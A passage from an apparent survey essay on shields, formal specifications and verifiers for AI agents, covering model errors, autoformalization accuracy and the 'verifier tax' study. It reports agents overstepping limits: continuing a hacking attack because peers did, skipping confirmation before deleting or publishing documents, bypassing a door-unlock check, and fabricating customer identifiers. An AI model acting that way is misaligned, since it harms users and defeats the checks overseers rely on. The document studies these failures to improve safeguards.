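### How an environment model can be wrong

Shield developers acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ends with open questions, including how to obtain a reliable model and how to maintain guarantees as the world changes.

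The simplest error is a missing hazard. If someone strings a power line between two buildings and nobody adds it to the drone's map, the shield will let the drone fly into it. More data helps only partly, because it can't prove that an event is impossible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates the range of probabilities that fit the observations. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 attempts, a 95% interval of the type it uses still allows that outcome a probability of up to 0.37%. To rule the outcome out, the paper has to assume either that all possible outcomes are already known or that each has at least a given minimum probability.

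A hazard can also be in the model but go unrecognized. A shield can ensure that the drone never enters a state marked "collision", but not that the camera software recognizes a crane as an obstacle. Similarly, a shop agent's language model might label "I think I'd like a refund" as a confirmed request, and a shield that allows refunds only for confirmed requests would then let the refund through.

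Often a shield's observations are not enough to determine which actions are safe. Suppose another aircraft is nearby but the sensors can't tell whether it is above or below the drone. Climbing is safe if the aircraft is below, and descending is safe if it is above. A cautious shield permits only actions that are safe in every situation that fits the observations, so it permits neither. It therefore has to restrict the drone much earlier to keep it out of such positions.

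*CAGE* (2026), a study of agents that act on uncertain tool results, proves that checking each uncertainty separately can fail. Suppose a shop allows automatic refunds of up to €100 for regular customers and €90 for new ones. The records list a customer as a regular who is owed €88, but the amount could be off by up to €5 and the customer might be new. If only the amount is wrong, the refund is at most €93, which is allowed for a regular, and if only the customer's status is wrong, €88 is allowed for a new customer. A shield that ran the two checks separately would therefore approve the refund, but if both are wrong, the shop could pay a new customer €93, which breaks the rule.

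Conditions may also change after engineers build the model, and the effect on the shield depends on which ones change. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), an agent trained to balance a pole on a moving cart had to do so for longer than in training. Its probability of staying safe fell from 100% to almost zero without a shield but remained at 100% with one. The physics stayed the same, so the shield's model was as good as before. Changing the physics, for example by using a heavier pole, would have been a harder test of the shield.

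An agent's own actions can also change its environment. Großmann describes Ensign and colleagues' study of predictive policing, in which software sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime because they are there, and the software then sends still more. A model of the city made before the software was in use would not include this feedback loop.

Engineers can guard against some changes by monitoring whether the model's assumptions still hold. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that enforces its safety rules until the environment violates the proof's assumptions. The agent may then take actions the proof doesn't cover, but it is trained to return to situations the model does cover. This reduces the danger, but the proof no longer guarantees safety.

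Several agents can cause harm together even if each has a shield. Suppose a shop uses one agent to refund card payments and another to issue gift cards as compensation. A customer complains to both. Each payment follows the rules, but the customer is compensated twice. A central shield that sees both agents' actions could prevent this, but if the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody to run such a shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems are undecidable when several agents act separately, although researchers have built central and decentralized shields for particular cases.

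Agents also influence one another in ways that are hard to model. Großmann cites an investigation by the research organization METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its intended task but decided to continue, partly because there were "peers doing it". An environment model would have to predict when other agents will follow a bad example.

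### What happens when a shield has to learn its model

A few experiments measure how shields perform when nobody gives them the correct probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares a shield that treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities with a robust shield, which plans for the worst probabilities that fit the data. The researchers tested both on two versions of each of three simulated tasks (media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman), using 10 to 20,000 samples of every action in every state.

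With small and medium amounts of data, the shield that used the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often missed the required level of safety, though its agents often earned high rewards. The robust shield met the requirement wherever the researchers could build it. Its agents earned less when data were scarce, and in a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. The tests were fairly small, with three training runs per setting and 15 episodes to estimate safety, so they couldn't have detected rare failures. The proof is stronger evidence, and it holds with a stated level of confidence. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a shield built from a fixed set of past data, and finds that this shield may block more actions than one built from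 the true probabilities.

Brorholt and colleagues tested shields that learn while the agent trains. The shield starts with the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. It estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience, and the algorithm recomputes the shield after every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if the agent could still keep the risk over the next 100 steps to 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits those closest in risk to the safest one. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times in five simulated environments and calculated the risk of the trained agents.

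In four environments, between 0% and 4.4% of episodes were unsafe. In the fifth, where an aircraft has to keep its distance from another that changes altitude at random, 8.3% were unsafe. The other aircraft's behaviour took a lot of data to learn, so the shield mostly fell back on the least bad action. It also made things worse by treating less familiar routes as riskier. The agent found a mediocre route early on, and the shield kept it there even when a safer one might have existed. Recomputing the shield more often, every 250 episodes, didn't help, and 12.9% of episodes were unsafe.

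Some of this risk would remain even if the learned probabilities were correct, because shields of this type don't guarantee a limit on total risk. In most of the environments, the learning shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities.

How far ahead the shield looked made a much bigger difference. In the "gravity" environment, a spacecraft-like agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into danger, then follows that road for 100 steps.

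| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.6 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 | 0% |

These figures suggest that an open-ended agent will be hard to shield. The crossroads shield worked once it looked 100 steps ahead, and its designers knew that the road was 100 steps long, but nobody knows how many steps may pass between an email and its worst consequence. In the gravity environment, looking further ahead made the agent safer, but the agent lost nearly all its reward.

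An older approach uses a neural network to learn the whole model. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), an agent with this kind of shield committed about a seventh as many violations after training as an unshielded agent, which is a large improvement but not a proof of safety.

The proofs for learned models depend on assumptions about which outcomes are possible. Brorholt and colleagues give the shield a list of possible outcomes, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes either such a list or a minimum probability. The experiments therefore test errors in the estimated likelihood of a known hazard, but not the effect of an unknown one, such as a power line missing from the map.

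### The reply from "guaranteed safe AI"

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept that the environment model is the hard part and propose to work on it directly. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their scheme, a safe system needs a safety specification, an environment model (called a world model) broad enough to cover every effect relevant to safety, and a verifier that proves that the AI satisfies the specification in that model. The proof may establish only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

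One ranking of world models runs from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the proof would hold in every possible world. At level 1, the model is a neural network that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully checked a model of causes and effects, which an AI may have drafted. At level 4, the model is proven to agree with the laws of physics. A single system can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

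Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and falls to 37% for 10,000. Calculating it requires a value for ε, which is hard to estimate because of unknown hazards.

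Another answer is that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out the complicated plans that people fear most, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate model is too. But the AI only needs to model the parts of the world its plan depends on, while the programme needs a model that covers every way an AI could cause harm. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no human could check, and Dalrymple and colleagues want models that people can audit.

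Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them openly. This seems right, and although stating the assumptions doesn't make them true, it is a good reason to prefer a shield with a written model to a vague assurance that the agent has passed its tests.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow for a set of possible human behaviours and the verifier should check the AI against each one. An absolute shield treats the wind the same way. This approach has the same drawback, because if the model allows for every customer being a fraudster, the safest policy is to give no refunds.

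By late 2026, progress was most visible in the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues had predicted that AI would do much of the expert work that formal proofs require. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof checked by the program Lean, so AI can now produce verified proofs of a difficulty that few people expected in 2024. Progress on world models is more modest. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* follows the programme's recipe, with an uncertain model, a formal specification and a proof that connects them, but the environments it models are streaming buffers and Pacman mazes. One of its authors, Alessandro Abate, also signed the 2024 paper, and another has a grant from ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked.

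Großmann argues that the guarantees depend on the chosen specification and world model, and that assuming a sufficiently accurate model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Better provers don't answer this criticism, because even a flawless proof may not hold for the real system if the model is wrong.

Yao goes further and argues that the idea is contradictory. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a complex task, yet making the result safe would require a complete list. Yao concludes that no AI can be a safety-critical system in the engineering sense. The delivery drone is a counterexample. Engineers can specify where the buildings are without knowing how to fly the drone well, so a network can learn to fly while a shield keeps the drone away from buildings. Yao's argument is stronger when the rule is "avoid harm", because the list of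 dangers may then be as long and open-ended as the task.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest starting with simpler cases, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That guarantee would be valuable however capable the AI sending the orders is. It also requires a much smaller model than one covering everything the AI might do, because it restricts only the synthesizer.

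### What would settle the dispute

No new theorem is likely to settle the dispute. The undecidability results will stand, and defenders of shields can accept them and design shields to refuse more actions. The open question is whether anyone can model an open-ended environment accurately enough for a shield to prevent harm without blocking most of the agent's work.

An experiment could test whether a specification covers a given agent. A team would build a shield for an agent that browses the web and runs its own code, and publish in advance the limit on harm that the shield is meant to guarantee and the share of harmless tasks they expect it to refuse. People who had no part in building the shield's model of the environment would then try to make the agent cause harm in ways the model omits. They would also change the websites, tools and other agents it deals with. Cases chosen by these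 attackers would be a tougher test than random ones. To support a limit of one harmful run in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 independent runs without harm.

If the shield's guarantee still held after several such changes, and the agent still finished most of its harmless tasks, the sceptics would have to give up the claim that no specification can cover an open-ended system. If testers kept finding new ways to cause harm as fast as the builders blocked the old ones, or if the shield stayed safe only by blocking nearly everything, the sceptics would be right about that agent. A shield could still be useful for an agent with a narrower job.

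## Whether written rules can be turned into correct specifications

Even when an agent has a narrow job, somebody has to turn its written rules into formulas. An airline's booking agent is a good test because it has few tools and the airline already has written rules. One rule might be that the agent can cancel a booking only after confirming the customer's identity and consent.

Although a new employee could follow this rule on the first day, a shield can't enforce it until someone decides which events count, what order they must come in, and what "confirming" means.

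### One rule, step by step

The specification's author starts by naming the events. Suppose the agent has one tool that identifies a customer and another that cancels a booking. Calls to either tool leave a record that a shield can check. The customer gives consent in conversation, which leaves no such record, so the author has to create an event for it, called Yes.

Next comes the order. A first attempt in temporal logic might be

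G(Cancel → Identify happened earlier and Yes happened earlier).

This allows too much. A customer could agree to cancel her flight to Rome, and the agent could then cancel her flight to Oslo. She could also identify herself correctly and then give the number of a stranger's booking. The formula has to tie the events to the same customer and the same booking.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write rules of this kind as formulas about the record of tool calls. One of theirs requires the agent to check, before it cancels a booking, that the customer hasn't already flown part of it. With the names simplified, it reads

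∀c : Cancel. ∃k : NotFlown. k ≺ c ∧ k.booking = c.booking ∧ k.result = true

For every cancellation c there must be a check k that came before it (≺), concerned the same booking and returned "true". Without the last two conditions, the agent could check a different booking, or find that the customer had already flown, and cancel anyway.

The rule about identity and consent needs similar links:

∀c : Cancel. ∃i : Identify. ∃s : Summary. ∃y : Yes.
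i ≺ s ≺ y ≺ c ∧ i.customer = owner(c.booking) ∧ s.booking = c.booking ∧ y.replyTo = s

The agent must identify the booking's owner, show a summary of what it is about to cancel, receive a yes to that summary, and only then cancel.

The specification also has to define "confirming". In Kamath and colleagues' example of an online shop, a successful lookup by email address counts as identification, although it shows only that the person knows the address. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, define consent for an agent that updates medical records. The agent must have restated which patient the change concerns, and the user must have agreed in their latest message. A program still has to recognize agreement in free text. The airline could avoid this with a button that shows the booking and the fee and creates the Yes event when pressed.

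The formula now looks thorough, but it still gets several cases wrong:

| Situation | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| The customer says yes, then "wait, don't" | Permits the cancellation, because there was an earlier yes |
| The fee rises after the customer agrees | Permits it |
| An impostor knows the owner's email address | Permits it, if a lookup by email counts as identification |
| A woman wants to cancel a trip that her son booked for her | Blocks it, because she isn't the owner |
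| The agent changes the booking's status to "cancelled" with a general editing tool | Never applies the rule |

An engineer can fix the first two by requiring that nothing relevant happened between the yes and the cancellation, and the last by adding the editing tool to the rule. But in the woman's case, the written rule doesn't settle whether "the customer" is the person who booked or the person who travels, so somebody at the airline has to decide.

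### Who writes the rules, and in what language

In AGENTSPEC, developers usually write the triggers, conditions and responses by hand. Wang and colleagues offer four general responses: ask the user, have the language model reconsider, carry out a preset action, or stop. For the airline, the trigger would be a cancellation and the response would be to ask the user. This makes consent much easier to handle, because the shield asks for it instead of having to find it in the conversation.

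The conditions are harder to specify. AGENTSPEC's examples include "is_destructive_cmd", for a command that would destroy data, and "is_fragile_object", for something a robot shouldn't throw. A developer has to program the test that each name stands for.

AGENT-C's language is built around the order in which calls happen. Before(A, …, B, …) means that a call to A needs an earlier call to B, and After means that a call to A must eventually be followed by one to B. Other operators cover fixed sequences, conditions on every call, and calls that must happen at least once. A rule can also query the company's records, for instance to check who owns a customer order.

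The formula that Kamath and colleagues print for the shop's identity rule adds conditions to the written version and leaves out parts of it. It requires that the order exist and belong to the identified customer, which any sensible reader would assume. But it omits the option of identifying a customer by name and zip code, accepting only an email lookup, and it covers only looking up an order, although the written rule applies to "any task". A complete rule set would need more formulas to cover the rest.

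For SOTERIA, a language model drafted the specifications, including a contract for each tool that stated what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool, for example, might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. The researchers checked the drafts, wrote missing rules by hand, and went through each policy clause by clause. They aimed for at least one formula for each rule that governed changes to data and that a shield could enforce from the record of tool calls. This took a few hours per domain and produced 24 formulas for an airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for a set of office and file-handling tasks.

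Mondl and colleagues automate more of the work with a pipeline that produces rules in Cedar, the language that AWS uses for its gateway. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy document. Cedar's own software then checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the rules match the original meaning, and Gemini 3 Pro revises them in response.

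Cedar has no memory of earlier requests, so a separate program has to compute facts about the session. The consent rule then simply forbids any change to a patient's record if "pending_write_confirmed" is false. Almost all the difficulty of handling consent is in the program that sets this value. The rule's description requires the agent to restate at least the patient's name and either a date of birth or a record number. According to a comment in the code, however, the program looks for a record number and a date of birth. An agent that gave the name and date of birth would therefore satisfy the description but might fail the program's test, and analyzing the Cedar rule alone could not reveal this mismatch.

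### How often translations keep their meaning

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of written rules into a specification. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on language-model agents and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct.

The figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which gave models plain-English descriptions of three kinds of puzzle, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. The models had to write each puzzle's starting position and goal in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Because the same puzzle can be written correctly in many ways, *Planetarium* converted each answer and the reference solution into graphs and checked whether they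 matched.

Without extra training, GPT-4o produced a file that a program could read in 96.1% of cases and that described a solvable puzzle in 94.4%, but the file described the right puzzle in only 24.8%. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, after training on this task.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate a refund rule. The models date from 2024, and the puzzles have a start and a goal but no safety rules. Many errors were also quite superficial. Models kept declaring types for the objects, as many published PDDL examples do, although these versions of the puzzles don't use types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. The gap between valid and correct still matters, because a company that only checked whether its software accepted the rules would have approved nearly all of GPT-4o's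 wrong answers.

Dantas and colleagues report the same gap for temporal logic, where leading models write valid formulas over 90% of the time but often miss the intended meaning. The survey found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. It also rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of its nine main claims, mostly because each rests on one or two narrow studies.

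A set of rules can be likely to contain an error even when each rule is probably correct. If each rule has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a set of 33 rules, the size of SOTERIA's set for the shop, has a 1 − 0.9³³, or about 97%, chance of containing at least one wrong rule. With a 1% error rate per rule, the chance is about 28%.

Some newer results bear more directly on shields. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AGENTSPEC rules for household robots. Of the actions that these rules flagged, 95.56% were truly hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. In driving tests, o1's rules prevented violations of traffic law in five of eight scenarios. The developers' own rules stopped every hazardous action in the household tests and every violation in the driving tests. So o1's errors were mostly omissions, which are more dangerous than false alarms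 because a missing rule never produces a refusal that somebody might question.

By 2026, models had become better at finding requirements. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to extract 509 requirements from the instructions for 87 tasks, then compared them with the tasks' hidden official tests. They matched 573 of the 585 tests to a requirement, although only 406 of the matches were fine-grained. They point out that a match doesn't show that the model recovered the test's exact condition, but the results do suggest that a current model rarely overlooks a topic altogether.

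*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested translation and enforcement together. Its system turns the instructions for an agent's add-ons into temporal rules and checks each run against them. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of violations, missing about one in 24, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. This is better evidence for shields than the puzzles are, since a mistranslated rule would tend to show up as a missed violation or a false alarm.

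### Replaying a hospital agent's decisions

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that read and update electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier created one with 88 rules. They had GPT-5.2 write the first draft, added more rules from a hazard analysis, and programmed 23 of the 88 by hand.

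Mondl and colleagues ran all 88 through their pipeline. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy some restrictions from the source code of Hong and colleagues' tools, because nobody could have derived them from the written policy. They then replayed recorded runs and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. The table covers the runs in which the hand-programmed rules were already active.

| | Ordinary tasks | Adversarial tasks |
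|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the 23 hand-programmed rules | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that the Cedar rules would have blocked | 167 of 300 (55.7%) | 42 of 49 (85.7%) |
| Blocked runs among those that tried to change a record | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover much more of the policy, since the hand-programmed rules had already prevented every violation they covered. That is probably true, but the numbers don't show that the additional rules are correct, because nobody labelled each run by whether it broke the written policy. A single rule forbidding all changes to records would have scored 100% in the last row.

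The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each across all the tests, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before changing a record. A live agent could respond to the refusal by asking the user, but a recorded one can't, so the replay doesn't show how many of these runs would have ended well after one more question. The study was designed to measure coverage, not how useful the agent remains, though Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn the protection off if rules are too strict.

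The pipeline also leaves out whole sections of the policy, such as those on clinical reasoning and on how the agent presents itself. A program could enforce these only by judging what the agent writes.

### How rules fail without an attacker

Some rules are faulty before anyone translates them into specifications. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that teach an agent a new job. Many skills contain safety rules in ordinary language. The researchers gave an agent harmless generated requests and looked for actions that broke the skill's own rules. They found violations in 120 of 402 skills from the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

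Some rules were ambiguous. A skill for the document service Coda requires "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before deleting anything. When a user asked the agent to delete a document, the agent decided that it wasn't in interactive mode because it was working autonomously. It added an option that suppresses the confirmation and deleted the document without asking.

Other rules didn't match the code. The same skill tells the agent to publish documents with a command and a confirmation option, but the command doesn't exist. When it failed, the agent sent a request directly to Coda's web service and published the document without confirmation. A smart-home skill required confirmation before unlocking a door, but its confirmation prompt failed silently when an agent ran the script. The skill also offered a general command that bypassed the check.

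In the remaining kind of failure, every step is acceptable but the combination isn't. An agent might publish a document after giving an outside collaborator permission to edit it. The collaborator can then change what the public sees, which neither the rule on permissions nor the rule on publishing covers.

None of these skills had a shield, so 30% isn't the failure rate of formal specifications. But a faithful translation wouldn't have solved the problems. The deletion rule would become

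G(interactive ∧ delete → confirmed earlier),

which an autonomous agent satisfies every time, because "interactive" is always false. A shield that watched for the publishing command would miss the direct web request. To prevent the unsafe combination, somebody would have to write a new rule connecting permissions with publishing.

### Why a proof can't find a wrong rule

Let φ be the formula a shield enforces and ψ what the airline wants. The safety proof shows that every run the shield permits satisfies φ. It doesn't show that every run satisfying φ also satisfies ψ, because ψ isn't part of the proof. If the airline wrote ψ down formally, that second formula could also fail to match what the airline wants.

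Suppose the airline promises free cancellation within 48 hours of booking, but an employee types 24 into the policy document. The model translates the document correctly and the shield enforces the resulting formula, so customers who cancel between 24 and 48 hours after booking lose money the airline owes them. The formula is consistent and matches the document, so only someone who knows about the promise can spot the mistake.

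Formal analysis can still find some bad rules. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write rules in Datalog, a database query language. Before using a rule set, an engineer can check it for contradictions, as with Cedar, and ask under what conditions it would allow a sensitive action. An engineer who asked when the airline's shield permits a cancellation might notice that a yes still counts after it has been withdrawn. But a person has to recognize the answer as wrong. Palumbo and colleagues accept that enforcement can't recover a condition the policy leaves out.

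This also limits what a perfect score can prove. He and colleagues report that agents using SOTERIA never broke a specification in their tests. They wrote the specifications themselves, and while auditing the results, they corrected some that they had encoded wrongly and added others that were missing. Any specification still missing after the audit would not have affected the score.

### Which remedies work

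The easiest remedy is a set of example runs with known answers. Each row in the airline table could become a test, such as "the customer says yes, then changes her mind, and the shield must block". People who can't read the formula can still decide what the shield should do in each run. The set needs plenty of runs that the shield must permit, which the MedAgentBench replay lacked. Tests only cover situations that somebody has thought of, although software can help find more. The search in *No Attack Required* took an average of 11 minutes per skill, but it relied on its own translation of each rule into a forbidden pattern, and that translation could also be wrong.

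Another option is back-translation, in which a second model that hasn't seen the original rule turns the formula back into English and a person compares the two versions. This would probably catch the gift-card rule that lost the word "existing", since the formula would come back as "any gift card". It works less well when the error is in the program behind a term such as "confirmed", because "Forbid the change unless it has been confirmed" sounds right whatever that program does.

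Using a model for the comparison too adds a risk, because it may make the same assumptions as the translator. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rate Coda's safety rules, it found them well written and clear, even though these were the rules that failed.

Expert review catches more errors. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a formula, to find omissions, and that every formula has a basis in the written requirements, to find inventions. SOTERIA's clause-by-clause review took only a few hours per domain, but it still missed some errors, and the reviewers were specialists in formal methods, whom most organizations don't employ.

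Settling ambiguities before translation also helps. Dantas and colleagues describe tools that ask the user what an unclear requirement means, and others that split a complicated requirement into simpler parts. Both reduce errors without eliminating them. *Who Holds the Pen?* is more cautious and makes a requirement binding only if the system can trace it to the source text and check it reliably. Vague or subjective requirements remain as advice to the agent. This avoids enforcing a bad guess, but the guarantee then covers only the binding requirements. Operators should be able to see which requirements are only advice.

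Finally, people can revise rules after something goes wrong. Comments in Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules describe one such change. The policy allows the agent to use patient data only for patient care. Earlier rules blocked a list of forbidden purposes, so a request could get through by giving an unlisted one, such as "research" or "audit". The new rule is better because it accepts only "patient care", but an agent can still enter that when it has another purpose.

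Rules can be revised before real harm occurs. *VIGIL* checked 216 runs of published skills and confirmed 34 violations. One came from a flaw in how several NVIDIA skills worked together, which NVIDIA acknowledged after the researchers reported it. Searching regularly for violations is much better than learning of them from customers' complaints. But revising a rule can't undo irreversible harm, so rules against such harm need tests and expert review before the first live session.

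### What a convincing study would look like

A good study of autoformalization would start with unpublished written policies from real companies, so that no model has trained on them. The people responsible for each policy would judge a large set of example runs, including many borderline ones, without seeing any formulas. An automatic system and a team of experts would then separately translate the same policies into formulas.

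Where the two translations differ, software could search for a run that one permits and the other blocks, and the policy's owners would decide which translation is right. This is more informative than counting matching formulas because it turns each disagreement into a concrete question, such as whether a mother can cancel a trip that her son booked. The search would miss errors that both translations share, so the study would also need the runs that the owners had judged beforehand.

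The results should list wrongly permitted and wrongly blocked runs separately and state how serious each mistake was. They should also cover the programs that decide whether a customer has "confirmed" something, since even a correct formula can't reliably enforce the rule if those programs are wrong.

The automatic system would have to translate about 300 independent rules without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 1% per rule. That is roughly nine policies the size of SOTERIA's shop policy, and more in practice, because mistakes within one policy tend to have a common cause. At a 1% error rate, a set of 33 rules still has a 28% chance of containing at least one faulty rule. A hospital or bank might therefore reasonably demand a rate below 0.1%, which would require about 3,000 rules translated without a mistake.

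Experts make mistakes too, so the automatic system doesn't need to be perfect. It would be reliable enough for a particular use if its rules wrongly permitted serious actions no more often than the experts' rules did, and didn't block legitimate actions much more often, after both sets had received the same amount of human review.

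## Whether blocking unsafe actions makes the whole task safe

Suppose an engineer has translated an airline's rules correctly, so the shield blocks exactly the calls the airline wants to forbid. A customer asks to cancel a flight, and the agent calls the cancellation tool before confirming the customer's identity. The shield blocks the call, which prevents a violation, but the customer still has the booking. The agent may then confirm the customer's identity and try again. It may also repeat the same call until the session ends, or reach the same result through actions that no rule covers.

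### Counting tasks instead of actions

The safe success rate (SSR) is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule along the way. For n tasks,

SSR = (1/n) Σ successᵢ · (1 − violationᵢ),

where successᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke at least one rule while working on it. A task completed with a violation is an unsafe success. The ordinary success rate counts both kinds.

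A shield can block most forbidden calls while the safe success rate stays low, as in this invented example of ten tasks:

| Tasks | Forbidden calls attempted | Forbidden calls blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Safe success |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Safe success, after the agent tried a permitted route |
| 3 to 8 | 16 | 16 | Failure, because the agent got stuck |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 1 | Unsafe success |
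| Total | 20 | 18 | 2 safe successes out of 10 |

The shield blocked 90% of the forbidden calls, but the safe success rate was 20%. A perfect shield would also have stopped the two calls that got through in tasks 9 and 10. The safe success rate would then have been between 20% and 40%, depending on whether the agent found another way to finish those tasks. The six tasks in which the agent got stuck would still have failed.

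### The verifier-tax experiment

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, looked for this gap in τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks that includes the camera return. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and built three kinds of agent from each:

- a single model that reads the company's rules and calls tools directly
- a planner, an actor and a verifier, in which the verifier checks each proposed action for general correctness
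- the same three roles, with the company's rules added to the verifier's instructions

When the verifier rejected an action, the actor received the reason and could try again. Each agent attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times, for 2,970 runs in total. A program searched the records for three kinds of violation: changing data before identifying the customer, carrying out an irreversible transaction without explicit consent, and using made-up identifiers.

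The table gives the safe success rate, followed by the ordinary success rate in brackets.

| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier without the rules | Verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% (22.7%) | 0.7% (25.3%) | 0.0% (23.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% (21.2%) | 0.0% (20.0%) | 0.6% (21.5%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% (28.7%) | 5.3% (26.0%) | 4.7% (25.3%) |
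| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% (4.9%) | 4.4% (5.5%) | 2.9% (5.5%) |

Safe success was below 5% in eleven of the twelve settings. Agents without a verifier did no better, so the verifier didn't cause the low rate. Its clearest effect was to make agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax.

They also measured how often an agent completed its task after an intervention. They report recovery rates from 21%, for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, to near zero in retail. The retail figure for that model is weak evidence because it comes from only three runs with a safety rejection, none of which succeeded.

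Low recovery should also be compared with the agents' low success rate overall. Across all runs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when they met neither a rejection nor a tool error, and 18.7% when they met only a rejection. These figures include unsafe successes, and the two groups of runs may have differed in difficulty, but they suggest that the agents failed mostly because they were poor at the tasks, with or without a rejection.

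Allowing more turns didn't help much either. In a separate retail test, Sah and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 turns to 80. Its success rate stopped improving at 30 turns, and its safe success rate stayed near zero.

### What the 94% counts

The study's most quoted figure is that verification stopped up to 94% of violations. In the abstract, the 94% refers to actions, but in the introduction and conclusion it refers to episodes, or whole runs. The results section defines it as the probability that the verifier intercepts a non-compliant tool call before it executes, so the figure is a share of actions. The exact value is 94.1%, and it applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in retail.

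A verifier that catches most forbidden calls can still miss at least one in many tasks. If it has a 94% chance of catching each call, independently of the others, and an agent attempts ten forbidden calls during a task, the chance of catching all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%.

Even a per-action figure is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found made-up identifiers in 93.7% of this model's retail runs. A likely explanation is that the verifier was instructed to approve any tool that searches for data, including the one that finds a customer by name and zip code. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The shop's system accepted this, and the task counted as completed. A verifier following these instructions would have approved the lookup.

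A fixed rule could catch such a lookup. Sah and colleagues propose one that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session, but they haven't tested it.

### Why the experiment doesn't test a formal shield

The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with the rules added to its instructions. This made it a judge model rather than a formal shield, and it could misinterpret things in the same way as the agent.

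The system also executed the actor's last proposal after three rejections in a row, which a shield would never do. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting those runs as failures would have changed the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

A bigger concern is that the audit may have been too strict. Sah and colleagues' main example of a safe recovery is a run on an airline task, using GPT-OSS-20B with the rule-aware verifier. The agent tries to refund a ticket that doesn't qualify, the verifier stops it, and the agent explains the rule and passes the customer to a human. The task receives full marks. Yet the main results list no safe successes for that model in that setting. Either the run came from outside the main experiment or the audit counted it as a violation.

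The definition of a made-up identifier could explain the second possibility. It includes any identifier that the agent didn't retrieve from the company's system, and in this run the customer supplied the user ID and booking number. If the audit counted identifiers supplied by customers as made up, the true safe success rates are higher than the published ones.

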